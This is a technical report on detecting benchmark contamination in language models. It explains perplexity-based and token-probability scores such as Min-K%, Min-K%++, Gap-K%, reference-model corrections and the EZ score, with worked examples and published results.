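# Detecting benchmark contamination from a model's perplexity and confidence, compared with probes that see only its text

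## Contamination, token probabilities and levels of access

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to score language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each question with its answer is called an item. A benchmark is contaminated for a model when items from it appear, verbatim or nearly so, in the model's training data. The model's score then reflects both ability and prior exposure, and nobody can separate the two from the score alone. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Some detectors use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of an item, while others use only the text that the model writes.

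*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one benchmark question, and then kept generating text past its answer. Some went on to reproduce other test items and their reference answers, none of which were in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and for 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Marking all such items wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place among the four to last. The model could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them, so the leaks that the test caught inflated its average by at most 16.6 points.

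### How items reach the training data

Developers can contaminate a model without cheating, because they collect text and code from the public web, where benchmarks are also published. In *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted developers by intent and judged most of them honest but negligent, meaning that they don't train on test items on purpose but do too little to keep them out.

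Some benchmarks are built from material that was already public. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that its makers drew from bug reports and fixes in open-source Python projects. Many model developers train on those projects, so a problem and its solution can enter the training data even if nobody downloads the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model in its audit could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter anyway, along with a good guess at the software release that introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

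Developers filter their training data for test items, usually by looking for runs of words that a training document shares with an item. For GPT-3 the run was 13 words long, according to Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*. Rewording a test item defeats this kind of filter. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the open training data of the Olmo 3 models by meaning and found reworded duplicates of 78% of the programming problems in CodeForces. Such paraphrases are borderline under the definition of contamination used here. They may well help a model on the test, but a detector that relies on the original wording has less to find.

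A leak can also be partial. Ravaut and colleagues separate cases where only the question leaked from cases where the answer leaked too. Some leaks do not involve training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five routes by which answer information reaches a model, including one where a model with web or file access finds the answers during the test run. This also inflates the score, but it does not change the probabilities that the trained model gives to an item.

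### What training does to an item's probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. Training on a benchmark item therefore raises the probability of that item's tokens, and detection by probabilities relies entirely on this effect.

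Scoring an existing text requires no writing. The tester feeds it in and reads off the probability of each actual token given the tokens before it. For a text x of N tokens, the probability of the whole is the product

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

A product of several hundred numbers below one is vanishingly small, and it shrinks with length. So researchers take the natural logarithm of each probability, the log-probability, and average:

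$$\text{mean log-probability} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Perplexity turns this average back into a more readable number:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp(-\,\text{mean log-probability}).$$

A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among three tokens at each step. The minimum is 1, for a text the model predicts with certainty. Many papers instead report the loss, which is the negative mean log-probability of the text's tokens, so low loss and low perplexity mean the same thing.

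Suppose a word problem contains the words "and then sold 47 lemons", one token each, and compare a model that never trained on the problem with one that did. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Token | Probability without exposure | Log-probability | Probability with exposure | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| then | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| sold | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
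| 47 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| lemons | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| **Mean** | | −1.09 | | −0.55 |
| **Perplexity** | | 3.0 | | 1.7 |

The number 47 is arbitrary, and a model without exposure is unlikely to assign it a much higher probability than 46. That single token supplies more than 70% of the total in the unexposed case. Raising its probability from 0.02 to 0.3, with nothing else changed, lowers the perplexity of the whole phrase from about 3.0 to about 1.7. A real tester sees only one of the two columns, so a perplexity of 1.7 might reflect either exposure or a phrase that any competent model can predict easily.

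### Exposure and inflation

Correctly detecting that an item was in the training data does not show how many points the exposure added to the model's score. In controlled experiments, exposure is a very poor guide to score inflation.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set of 5,000 competition problems. The largest model had 344 million parameters. With a single copy, almost all the models reached a lower loss on the test set than the estimated minimum for unlimited training on clean data. Their scores, however, stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies and jumped only at around a hundred. With one to ten copies, a detector that uses token probabilities could therefore correctly identify exposure while the score was still roughly fair. When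 the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, even the heavily contaminated models' scores fell back to the baseline, so the gain came from memorised text.

Scores on multiple-choice tests seem to inflate sooner, probably because the model only has to prefer the right option, not reproduce a long solution. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that four copies of a mixed set of such questions raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion, after the same amount of training. The effect shrinks with more training on fresh text. For the smaller model, twelve copies raised accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the data that a standard rule prescribes for its size, but had no measurable effect at fifteen times the prescribed amount.

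A model that seems to have forgotten test data may still be affected by it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python tasks), into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, contaminated and clean models scored about the same. Both then went through post-training, the later stage that shapes a model for particular tasks, on clean data only. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in all but one of the reported comparisons. Checking only the base models' scores would have missed this effect.

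Direct exposure to a benchmark late in training can raise scores much more. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% over six benchmarks after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set) on a mixture that included three copies of those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on clean examples alone.

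*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of inflation so far. Singh built 2,048 new tasks whose right answers each depend on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. Singh then trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task has both an exposed and an unexposed score. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. These figures don't predict inflation on real benchmarks, because Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength. But the same training recipe had effects that differed threefold, which is reason enough not to infer the number of points gained from a detector's result.

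### Levels of access

What a tester can compute depends on what the model's owner lets out.

- **Black-box access**: the tester sees only the text that the model returns.
- **Grey-box access**: the tester also sees token probabilities, but not the weights.
- **White-box access**: the tester has the weights, and so can compute the probabilities and anything else.

Perplexity needs grey-box access. A tester who can download a model's weights has it automatically, but commercial products vary in whether they reveal probabilities. Few methods use the weights for anything beyond computing probabilities. One exception is MoPe, described in *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), which adds random noise to the weights and measures how far the log-probability of a text drops. Dekoninck and colleagues knew of no contamination detector that required white-box access. They also remark in passing that grey-box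 methods "often perform better" than black-box ones.

A tester who holds the training data can search it directly for the benchmark items. Dekoninck and colleagues call this oracle access. The search is still laborious because the data is large and items may be paraphrased, but it requires no inference from the model's behaviour. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) classifies it as a white-box method, which blurs the distinction between access to a model and access to its training data.

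Several papers use "black-box" to mean only "without the weights", and apply it to methods that need the model's probabilities. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced a widely used score called Min-K% Prob and describe their setting as black-box, but assume that the detector can compute token probabilities for any text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, where their method queries the model only for log-probabilities. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the term the same way. In privacy research, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still applies it to attacks that use a classifier's confidence in the correct label. This report calls such methods grey-box, as do Niu,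 Ge and Huang (2026) in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. They cannot be run on a chatbot that returns only text, although the older papers' use of "black-box" may suggest that they can.

### Membership inference and how to score it

Membership inference, a term from privacy research, means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The detector has to say which it was. It computes a score and answers "member" when the score passes a threshold. The simplest version flags any example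 whose loss is low enough, which for text means low perplexity.

Item-level detection tests whether a particular benchmark item was in the training data. Benchmark-level detection tests whether any of the items were, without identifying which. Oren and colleagues, for instance, test whether a model gives a benchmark higher probability in its published order than in shuffled orders, which can't be done with a single item. With item-level results, a tester can drop the flagged items and score the model on the rest. Dekoninck and colleagues doubt that this score is comparable with a clean model's, since contamination with part of a benchmark can raise performance on the other part. A positive benchmark-level result gives reason to distrust the score but doesn't show how many items leaked.

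Choosing a detector's threshold means trading off the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it catches, against the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The usual summary over all thresholds is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

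AUROC gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all non-members. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss detector on an image classifier and found that it was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but caught no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the strongest candidates for membership, it was right 48% of the time, while among the 1% with the highest loss it was always right. Nearly all its advantage over chance therefore came from identifying non-members.

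Text detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ widely at a low false-positive rate. Niu and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one, SimMIA, on Wikipedia passages and a model called OPT-6.7B. The AUROCs were 0.87 for the new detector and 0.86 for SimMIA, but at a 5% false-positive rate the new detector caught 49% of the passages that were in the training data and SimMIA caught 14%. If these rates carried over to a benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 of them in the training data, either detector would wrongly flag 45 of the 900 clean items. SimMIA would correctly flag 14 items and the new detector 49, so nearly half of even the new detector's flags would be wrong. This is why the preferred measure is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, which would mean at most nine false flags on average for the same benchmark.

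## Scoring an item by its perplexity and its least likely tokens

The simplest grey-box detector is the low-loss rule. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analysed this kind of rule for machine learning models in general, and most later scores for text refine it. Applied to a benchmark item, it takes three steps:

1. Write the item out as one text, as close as possible to the form it would have had in the training data.
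2. Feed the text to the model and compute the loss, the negative mean log-probability of its tokens.
3. Flag the item as a member if the loss is below a threshold.

Training lowers the loss of a text through many small corrections, one for each token. To predict a token, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) shows that a training step raises the raw score of the actual next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability. The correction is therefore strongest where the model gave the actual next token the lowest probability. In the word problem about lemons, the push on "47" is 0.98 and the push on "and" is only 0.1.

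Training on one text also lowers the loss on similar texts, including non-members, so the detector can use only the difference between the two groups. Yeom and colleagues made this exact for a randomised version of the rule. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and some maximum B, and that the detector answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. Then its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by

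$$\frac{\text{average loss on fresh examples} - \text{average loss on training examples}}{B}.$$

The gap in average loss between members and non-members is the usual measure of overfitting. With a maximum loss of 10 and a gap of 0.1, the detector flags members only one percentage point more often than non-members. A fixed threshold can do better, but it also separates the groups poorly when their averages are close together compared with the spread of losses within each group.

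### Choosing the threshold

A tester who knows the distribution of losses in both groups can check which group more often produces the observed loss. Yeom and colleagues also consider testers who know less. A tester who knows only the model's typical error on its training data can use that error as the threshold, assuming the error on new data is not much larger. A tester can also train substitute models on data from the same source and measure their errors on training data and new data. Shi and colleagues point out that this is usually impossible for large language models because outsiders lack the training data and could not afford the training.

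Shi and colleagues instead used labelled examples to find out which copyrighted books GPT-3 had trained on. Their members were 50 books that earlier work had shown ChatGPT had memorised, and their non-members were 50 books first published in 2023. They took 100 snippets of 512 words from each book and chose the threshold that classified the most snippets correctly. When they applied this threshold to 100 other books, it flagged more than half of the snippets in nearly 90 of them.

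I would not expect such a threshold to travel well.

 

Typical loss differs between novels and maths problems, so a threshold chosen on one may not suit the other. A threshold that maximises accuracy on an even mix of seen and unseen items may also produce many false positives. For a benchmark, a tester could score several hundred new items of the same kind, written after the model's training ended, and set the threshold so that only 1% of them fall below it. Most papers avoid the problem by reporting AUROC, which doesn't provide a cut-off for an unfamiliar model.

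### Question, answer or both

A tester also has to decide which tokens to average. Yeom and colleagues analyze a loss that compares a model's response to an input with the correct response. For a benchmark item, that corresponds to averaging only the answer's tokens, with the question as preceding text.

Suppose a question has 60 tokens and its answer has five, and exposure raises the log-probability of each answer token by 1 while leaving the question unchanged. The answer's mean log-probability rises by 1, but the mean over the whole item rises by only 5/65, or about 0.08. Fine-tuning may produce this pattern because it often trains a model on the answers only, and a score averaged over the whole item would then show little of the change.

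Scoring only the answer has a different weakness, because a model that can solve the problem gives the right answer a high probability even if it has never seen the item. The loss on the question depends less on ability, since mathematical skill does not help a model predict that the shopkeeper sold 47 lemons. But a low loss on the question does not show that the answer leaked with it. Reporting the two losses separately shows whether the loss is low on the question, the answer or both.

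### Min-K%: only the least likely tokens

Most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict with or without exposure, so averaging over all of them dilutes the signal. Shi and colleagues therefore keep only the hardest ones. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is

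$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{i \in S_k} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}),$$

where S_k contains the k% of positions with the lowest probabilities. A higher score points to membership. They tried values of k from 10 to 50 on held-out data, found that 20 worked best and used it throughout.

In the five-token phrase about lemons, Min-K% with k = 40 keeps two tokens, "47" and "then". Their average log-probability rises from about −2.30 without exposure to −0.95 with it, while the mean over all five tokens rises from −1.09 to −0.55. The Min-K% score rises more because only the log-probability of "47" changed, and Min-K% divides that change by two instead of five. This larger rise helps detection only if Min-K% doesn't increase the spread of scores among non-members just as much.

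To test this, Shi and colleagues built a dataset called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events. The members are 394 articles from before 2017, and the non-members are 394 articles about events from 2023 onwards, after the tested models' training. Min-K% averaged an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.67 for perplexity, across five models with 2.8 to 66 billion parameters and both original and reworded passages. However, old and new articles may differ in ways that have nothing to do with training, which is a serious drawback of splitting by date that a later section discusses.

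Another of their experiments is closer to benchmark contamination. They inserted 200 examples from each of four datasets into 27 million tokens of web text, continued training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the mixture, and held back 200 other examples from each dataset as non-members.

| Dataset | Perplexity (AUROC) | Min-K% (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
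| CommonsenseQA | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| **Average** | **0.84** | **0.86** |

Min-K% had the highest AUROC in every comparison, but by at most 0.03. The strength of the training affected detection far more than the choice of score. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller, the AUROC of Min-K% fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on BoolQ and from 0.74 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA.

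### Min-K%++: unlikely compared with what?

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training text, because such text has no very unlikely tokens. Min-K% may also miss training text full of names and numbers, because those tokens can keep low probabilities even after the model has partly learned the text.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, respond by judging each token against the alternatives at the same position. For token i they compute

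$$z_i = \frac{\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where x_{<i} stands for all the tokens before position i. The two new quantities are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the vocabulary, with each candidate token v weighted by its own probability:

$$\mu_i = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<i}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<i}) \left(\ln p(v \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i\right)^2}.$$

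Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest k% of the z values. It requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, whereas Min-K% requires only the probabilities of the item's own tokens.

Two invented cases show how z differs from the log-probability that Min-K% uses. In both, the actual token has probability 0.2, so its log-probability is −1.61 and Min-K% scores it the same. In the flat case, eight other tokens have probability 0.1 each, so the actual token is the most likely one and z is +2. In the peaked case, a single other token has probability 0.8, so the actual token is much less likely than the alternative and z is −2.

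Zhang and colleagues base the choice of μ on how models are trained. They argue that, for continuous data, the usual training objective tends to place training examples at or near local peaks of the learned probability, so slightly changing one coordinate of an example makes it less probable. They checked this on an image model by altering single pixels of training images. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, so by analogy they compare the actual token's probability with those of the other candidates. Dividing by σ puts positions with narrow and wide distributions on a common scale.

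Subtracting μ and dividing by σ each improved detection on WikiMIA with LLaMA-13B. The raw log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.680, subtracting only μ gave 0.773, dividing only by σ gave 0.750, and doing both gave 0.848.

Min-K%++ looks better on that model than on others, however. On the same 32-word passages, it improved on Min-K% by only 4 points with Pythia-6.9B (a point here is 0.01 of AUROC). Three of the five models behind the paper's headline averages are LLaMA models. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on WikiMIA using five models from other families, and reported 0.677 for Min-K%++ and 0.676 for Min-K%.

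The advantage is also small on MIMIR, whose members and non-members come from the training and test portions of the Pile, a public corpus. With the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0.549 for plain loss, 0.559 for Min-K% and 0.587 for Min-K%++. With the smallest Pythia model, Min-K%++ did slightly worse than Min-K%.

### Three variants from 2026

Three newer methods add other signals. Gap-K% (Kwak and Kim) compares each token with the model's top choice. Positional Decay Reweighting (*PDR*; Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives early tokens more weight. Energy Transfer Detection, a free-energy score by Ke and colleagues, adjusts the loss for the model's uncertainty.

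| Method | Test set | Gain over Min-K%++ in points, original text | Gain in points, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-K% | WikiMIA, 32 / 64 / 128 words | 2.1 / 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 / 2.0 |
| PDR with Min-K%++ | WikiMIA, 32 / 64 / 128 words | 0.7 / 0.9 / 2.3 | 0.4 / 3.7 / 4.7 |
| Free-energy score | WikiMIA, all lengths | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Free-energy score | StackMIAsub (Stack Exchange posts split by date) | 4.1 | 3.1 |

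The rows average over different sets of models, so they don't rank the three methods against one another.

**Gap-K%** replaces μ in the formula above with the log-probability of the most likely token. The result is zero when the actual token is the most likely one and negative otherwise. It is 0 in the invented flat case and −2.5 in the peaked case. The rationale is that training strongly corrects confident wrong predictions, as described earlier, so they should be rarer in training text. They were slightly rarer with Pythia-12B, where 35.5% of tokens in members and 39.9% in non-members fell more than three standard deviations below the most likely token.

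Gap-K% then averages the values over a sliding window of three or six neighbouring tokens and keeps the lowest 20% of the windows. This smoothing seems to help more than the gap. In a test where Min-K%++ scored 0.726, only switching to the top choice gave 0.723, only smoothing gave 0.738, and doing both gave 0.748. Smoothing after shuffling the tokens barely helped, which suggests that traces of training span phrases. On MIMIR, most results were close to chance.

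**PDR** gives earlier tokens more weight because a model is usually most uncertain at the start of a text, when it has little context. High confidence there is therefore better evidence of memorisation than high confidence later on. In the main version, the weight falls linearly from 1 at the first token to 0 at the last. For Min-K% and Min-K%++, Liu and colleagues select the lowest-scoring tokens first and then apply the weights. In one test, reversing the weights cut the AUROC of Min-K%++ from 0.698 to 0.610.

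On MIMIR the gain was only 0.4 points, from 0.554 to 0.558. These averages leave out two of the seven sources because their uneven structure doesn't fit the premise. Benchmark items may also fit it poorly, because an answer that follows the question has almost no effect on the score under these weights.

**The free-energy score** starts from a token's loss and subtracts a multiple of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was before it saw the token:

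$$f_i = -\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \lambda h_i, \qquad h_i = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<i}) \ln p(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

Ke and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and average f over the first occurrence of each distinct token, because repeated tokens are easier to predict from the text itself. A low score suggests that the text was in the training data. The name comes from physics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. The entropy h is −μ, so with λ = 1 the formula would be the numerator of Min-K%++ with its sign reversed. In the invented cases, f is 0.53 for the flat distribution and 1.36 for the peaked one, even though the loss is 1.61 in both.

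Subtracting entropy helps because loss and entropy rise and fall together from text to text, so much of the irrelevant variation cancels. In measurements on WikiMIA, the correction cut the variance of the difference between members and non-members to 47% of its former value. The separation in standard deviations improved by only 19%, which implies that the correction also removed almost a fifth of the average difference. The gain is larger where false positives are rare. At a 5% false-positive rate on WikiMIA, the score detected 22.0% of members, compared with 15.7% for Min-K%++.

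### Short items

Many benchmark questions are a sentence or two long. With k = 20, Min-K% scores a 30-token question on just six tokens, so one unusual name or number can decide the result. Shi and colleagues found that detection improved with text length. In their insertion experiment, results were best on film reviews and worst on the short questions of TruthfulQA, which fits that pattern, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

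*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes Min-K%++ as a remedy for the dependence on length and the instability on short texts. The results of Zhang and colleagues partly support this. Averaged over their five models, Min-K% rose from 0.678 at 32 words to 0.710 at 128, while Min-K%++ stayed between 0.772 and 0.786. But Ke and colleagues saw the AUROC of Min-K%++ drop by 5.1 points between 128 and 256 words. Even Min-K%++ has almost no tokens to average when the tester scores only a one-letter answer.

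### Low perplexity may only mean easy text

A model can predict a text well without having trained on it, which is the basic objection to all these scores. Stock phrases, standard question formats and well-known facts all have low perplexity. An unseen question about the capital of France will probably have a lower loss than a memorised problem full of arbitrary numbers. Contamination is also harder to detect in easy text, because training can barely raise token probabilities that are already near 1.

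Perplexity has an average AUROC of 0.67 on WikiMIA. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, this would put the centres of the two curves only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Most of the variation in perplexity would then come from the texts themselves, not from membership.

Min-K%++ and the free-energy score use the tested model's uncertainty to correct for a text's difficulty. This correction can't be complete, because training on a text may also make the model more certain about what comes next. Other methods use a measure from outside the tested model, such as a reference model's score.

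Min-K% and Min-K%++ do not reliably beat plain loss either. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested them on newer models in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. For Olmo3-7B-Instruct, the members were scientific papers from its training data and the non-members were later papers. Plain loss reached an AUROC of 0.711, Min-K% 0.644 and Min-K%++ 0.374, which means Min-K%++ usually ranked the non-member higher. On a version of WikiMIA designed to reduce the differences between old and new articles, the three methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.454 to 0.506 with Qwen2-7B, no better than guessing.

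## Correcting for text that any model finds easy

Two texts in a benchmark can have the same perplexity for different reasons. Suppose a model never trained on the question "How many apples does Tom have left?" but trained once on the sentence "Ingvild ferried 47 lemons to Tórshavn". The model might give both a loss of 1.1, or a perplexity of about 3. The apples question has a low loss because its wording is common, and the lemons sentence because it was in the training data, so no perplexity threshold can separate them.

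Min-K% can even rate an easy unseen text as more likely to be training data than a harder text that was in the training set. In an illustration in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, an unseen text with words like "boys" and "great" scores higher (−0.88) than a training text with "erudite" and "conundrum" (−2.94).

The remedy is to compare the loss with an estimate of what it would have been without exposure. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, write the general rule as

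$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } L(x) - d(x) < \gamma,$$

where L(x) is the tested model's loss, d(x) is the estimated difficulty of the text and γ is the threshold. If the loss without exposure would have been 1.1 for the apples question and 1.6 for the lemons sentence, the differences are 0 and −0.5, and a threshold of −0.3 flags only the lemons sentence. The hard part is d(x), which the tester can't observe and has to approximate. Some of the approximations below divide by the estimate instead of subtracting it.

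| Correction | Where the estimate comes from | What the tester needs besides the tested model's probabilities | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed length | The item's size after file compression | A standard compression program | One run of the tested model |
| Lower-casing | The tested model's perplexity on the item without capitals | Nothing | Two runs |
| Reference model | Another model's loss on the item | A comparable model that has not seen the item | One run of each model |
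| Neighbours | The tested model's loss on slightly altered copies | A way to make the copies, often another model | About 101 runs for 100 copies |
| Token frequencies | How common each token is in general | A large body of text, counted once | One run |

### Compressed length and lower-casing

The two cheapest corrections come from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a study of what GPT-2 had memorised. The researchers had the model write hundreds of thousands of texts and looked for memorised ones among those with the lowest perplexity. Many turned out to be trivial, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" over and over. They therefore tried these scores, for which a low value points to membership:

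$$\text{zlib score} = \frac{L(x)}{\text{bits in } x \text{ after compression}}, \qquad \text{lower-case score} = \frac{\text{perplexity}(x)}{\text{perplexity}(x \text{ in lower case})}.$$

The compression program zlib shortens repeated strings, so a repetitive text has a small denominator and no longer looks memorised. Lower-casing a headline should raise its perplexity sharply if the model has memorised it with its exact capitals.

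For each score, the researchers checked 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked texts against the web and GPT-2's training data. Among texts that GPT-2 had written without a prompt, 9 of the 100 chosen by perplexity were memorised, compared with 59 for zlib and 53 for lower-casing. Zlib mostly found common material such as headlines and licences, while lower-casing found headlines and error logs with unusual capitals.

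Benchmark items seldom contain repeated text, so zlib has much less to correct. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared several scores on nine pairs of a model and its fine-tuning dataset. Zlib averaged an AUROC of 0.65, the same as plain loss. Zlib also contains no information about English, so it can't correct for a stock phrase that occurs only once in the text. Because compressed size grows with length while the loss is an average per token, the ratio makes long items look more like members than short ones. This didn't affect the comparison, where all the texts were 128 tokens long, but real benchmark items vary in length.

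Lower-casing gives inconsistent results. In *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, it beat perplexity on books with GPT-3 (0.671 against 0.635) but did worse on Wikipedia articles with all four models tested. It can't work for Chinese, which has no capitals, and it barely changes a maths problem made up mostly of digits and lower-case words.

### A second model as the yardstick

A reference model, one that has not trained on the item, gives a more direct estimate of difficulty. The tester subtracts its loss from the tested model's loss. For two models that split text into the same N tokens, this is a likelihood ratio in another form:

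$$L_{\text{tested}}(x) - L_{\text{reference}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \ln \frac{p_{\text{tested}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}.$$

The full likelihood-ratio test, which Carlini and colleagues developed, takes far more compute. The tester trains many models with the example and many without it, then computes how much more probable the observed score is among the models trained with it. This can require hundreds of extra models, so for language models testers usually use a single reference model instead.

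Mattern and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on half of a dataset, used the other half as non-members, and tried references increasingly similar to the tested model. The table gives the AUROC, with the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets.

| Score | News summaries | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.64 (3.5%) | 0.60 (2.1%) | 0.52 (1.1%) |
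| Reference: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0.76 (4.2%) | 0.75 (5.7%) | 0.54 (1.2%) |
| Reference: trained on similar data, two versions | 0.75–0.78 (4.8–4.9%) | 0.77–0.81 (6.5–6.6%) | not tested |
| Reference: trained on other texts from the same source | 0.94 (18.9%) | 0.89 (13.9%) | 0.90 (11.7%) |
| 100 neighbours, no reference model | 0.79 (8.3%) | 0.77 (7.4%) | 0.62 (2.3%) |

Training the reference model on data from the same source improved detection greatly, but training it on merely similar data hardly helped more than using the original GPT-2. When the researchers varied how long they trained the reference, detection improved substantially only once the reference's perplexity on new text came very close to the tested model's. These figures somewhat overstate how well the references work, because the researchers kept the version of each that gave the best detection.

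A poor correction can detect less contamination than no correction at all. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on data that included half the items of four benchmarks, each repeated five times. At a 1% false-positive rate, plain perplexity caught 21% of the leaked items on average, while correcting by lower-casing the text caught 14% and correcting with a reference model caught 5%. Every correction adds its own estimation error to the score, and that error can outweigh the variation the correction removes.

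### Counting only the tokens the model gets wrong

A method that Ilić and colleagues published in January 2026 gets much more out of a reference model without training anything. It applies to fine-tuned models, and its reference is the same model before fine-tuning. For each token, the tester computes the change in log-probability:

$$\delta_i = \ln p_{\text{tested}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \ln p_{\text{reference}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

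The tester then keeps only the error positions, where the tested model's most likely token is not the actual one. The score divides the total of all increases by the total of all decreases:

$$\text{EZ}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{errors}} \max(\delta_i, 0)}{\sum_{\text{errors}} \max(-\delta_i, 0)}.$$

If the changes at five error positions are +0.8, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, the score is 1.6/0.4 = 4. A high score suggests membership, because training corrects the least likely tokens most strongly. Training on a member directly raises its unlikely tokens, though often not enough to make them the model's first choice, while a non-member's tokens move up or down only as a side effect of training on other texts.

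Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, EZ averaged an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.78 for the difference in loss with the same reference. The gap is wider at low false-positive rates. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, EZ caught 66% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while the difference in loss caught 5%. The choice of tokens explains more of EZ's advantage than the ratio does. In a smaller test, EZ scored 0.895 at error positions and 0.797 at all other positions. Just counting the share of error positions where the probability rose scored 0.904.

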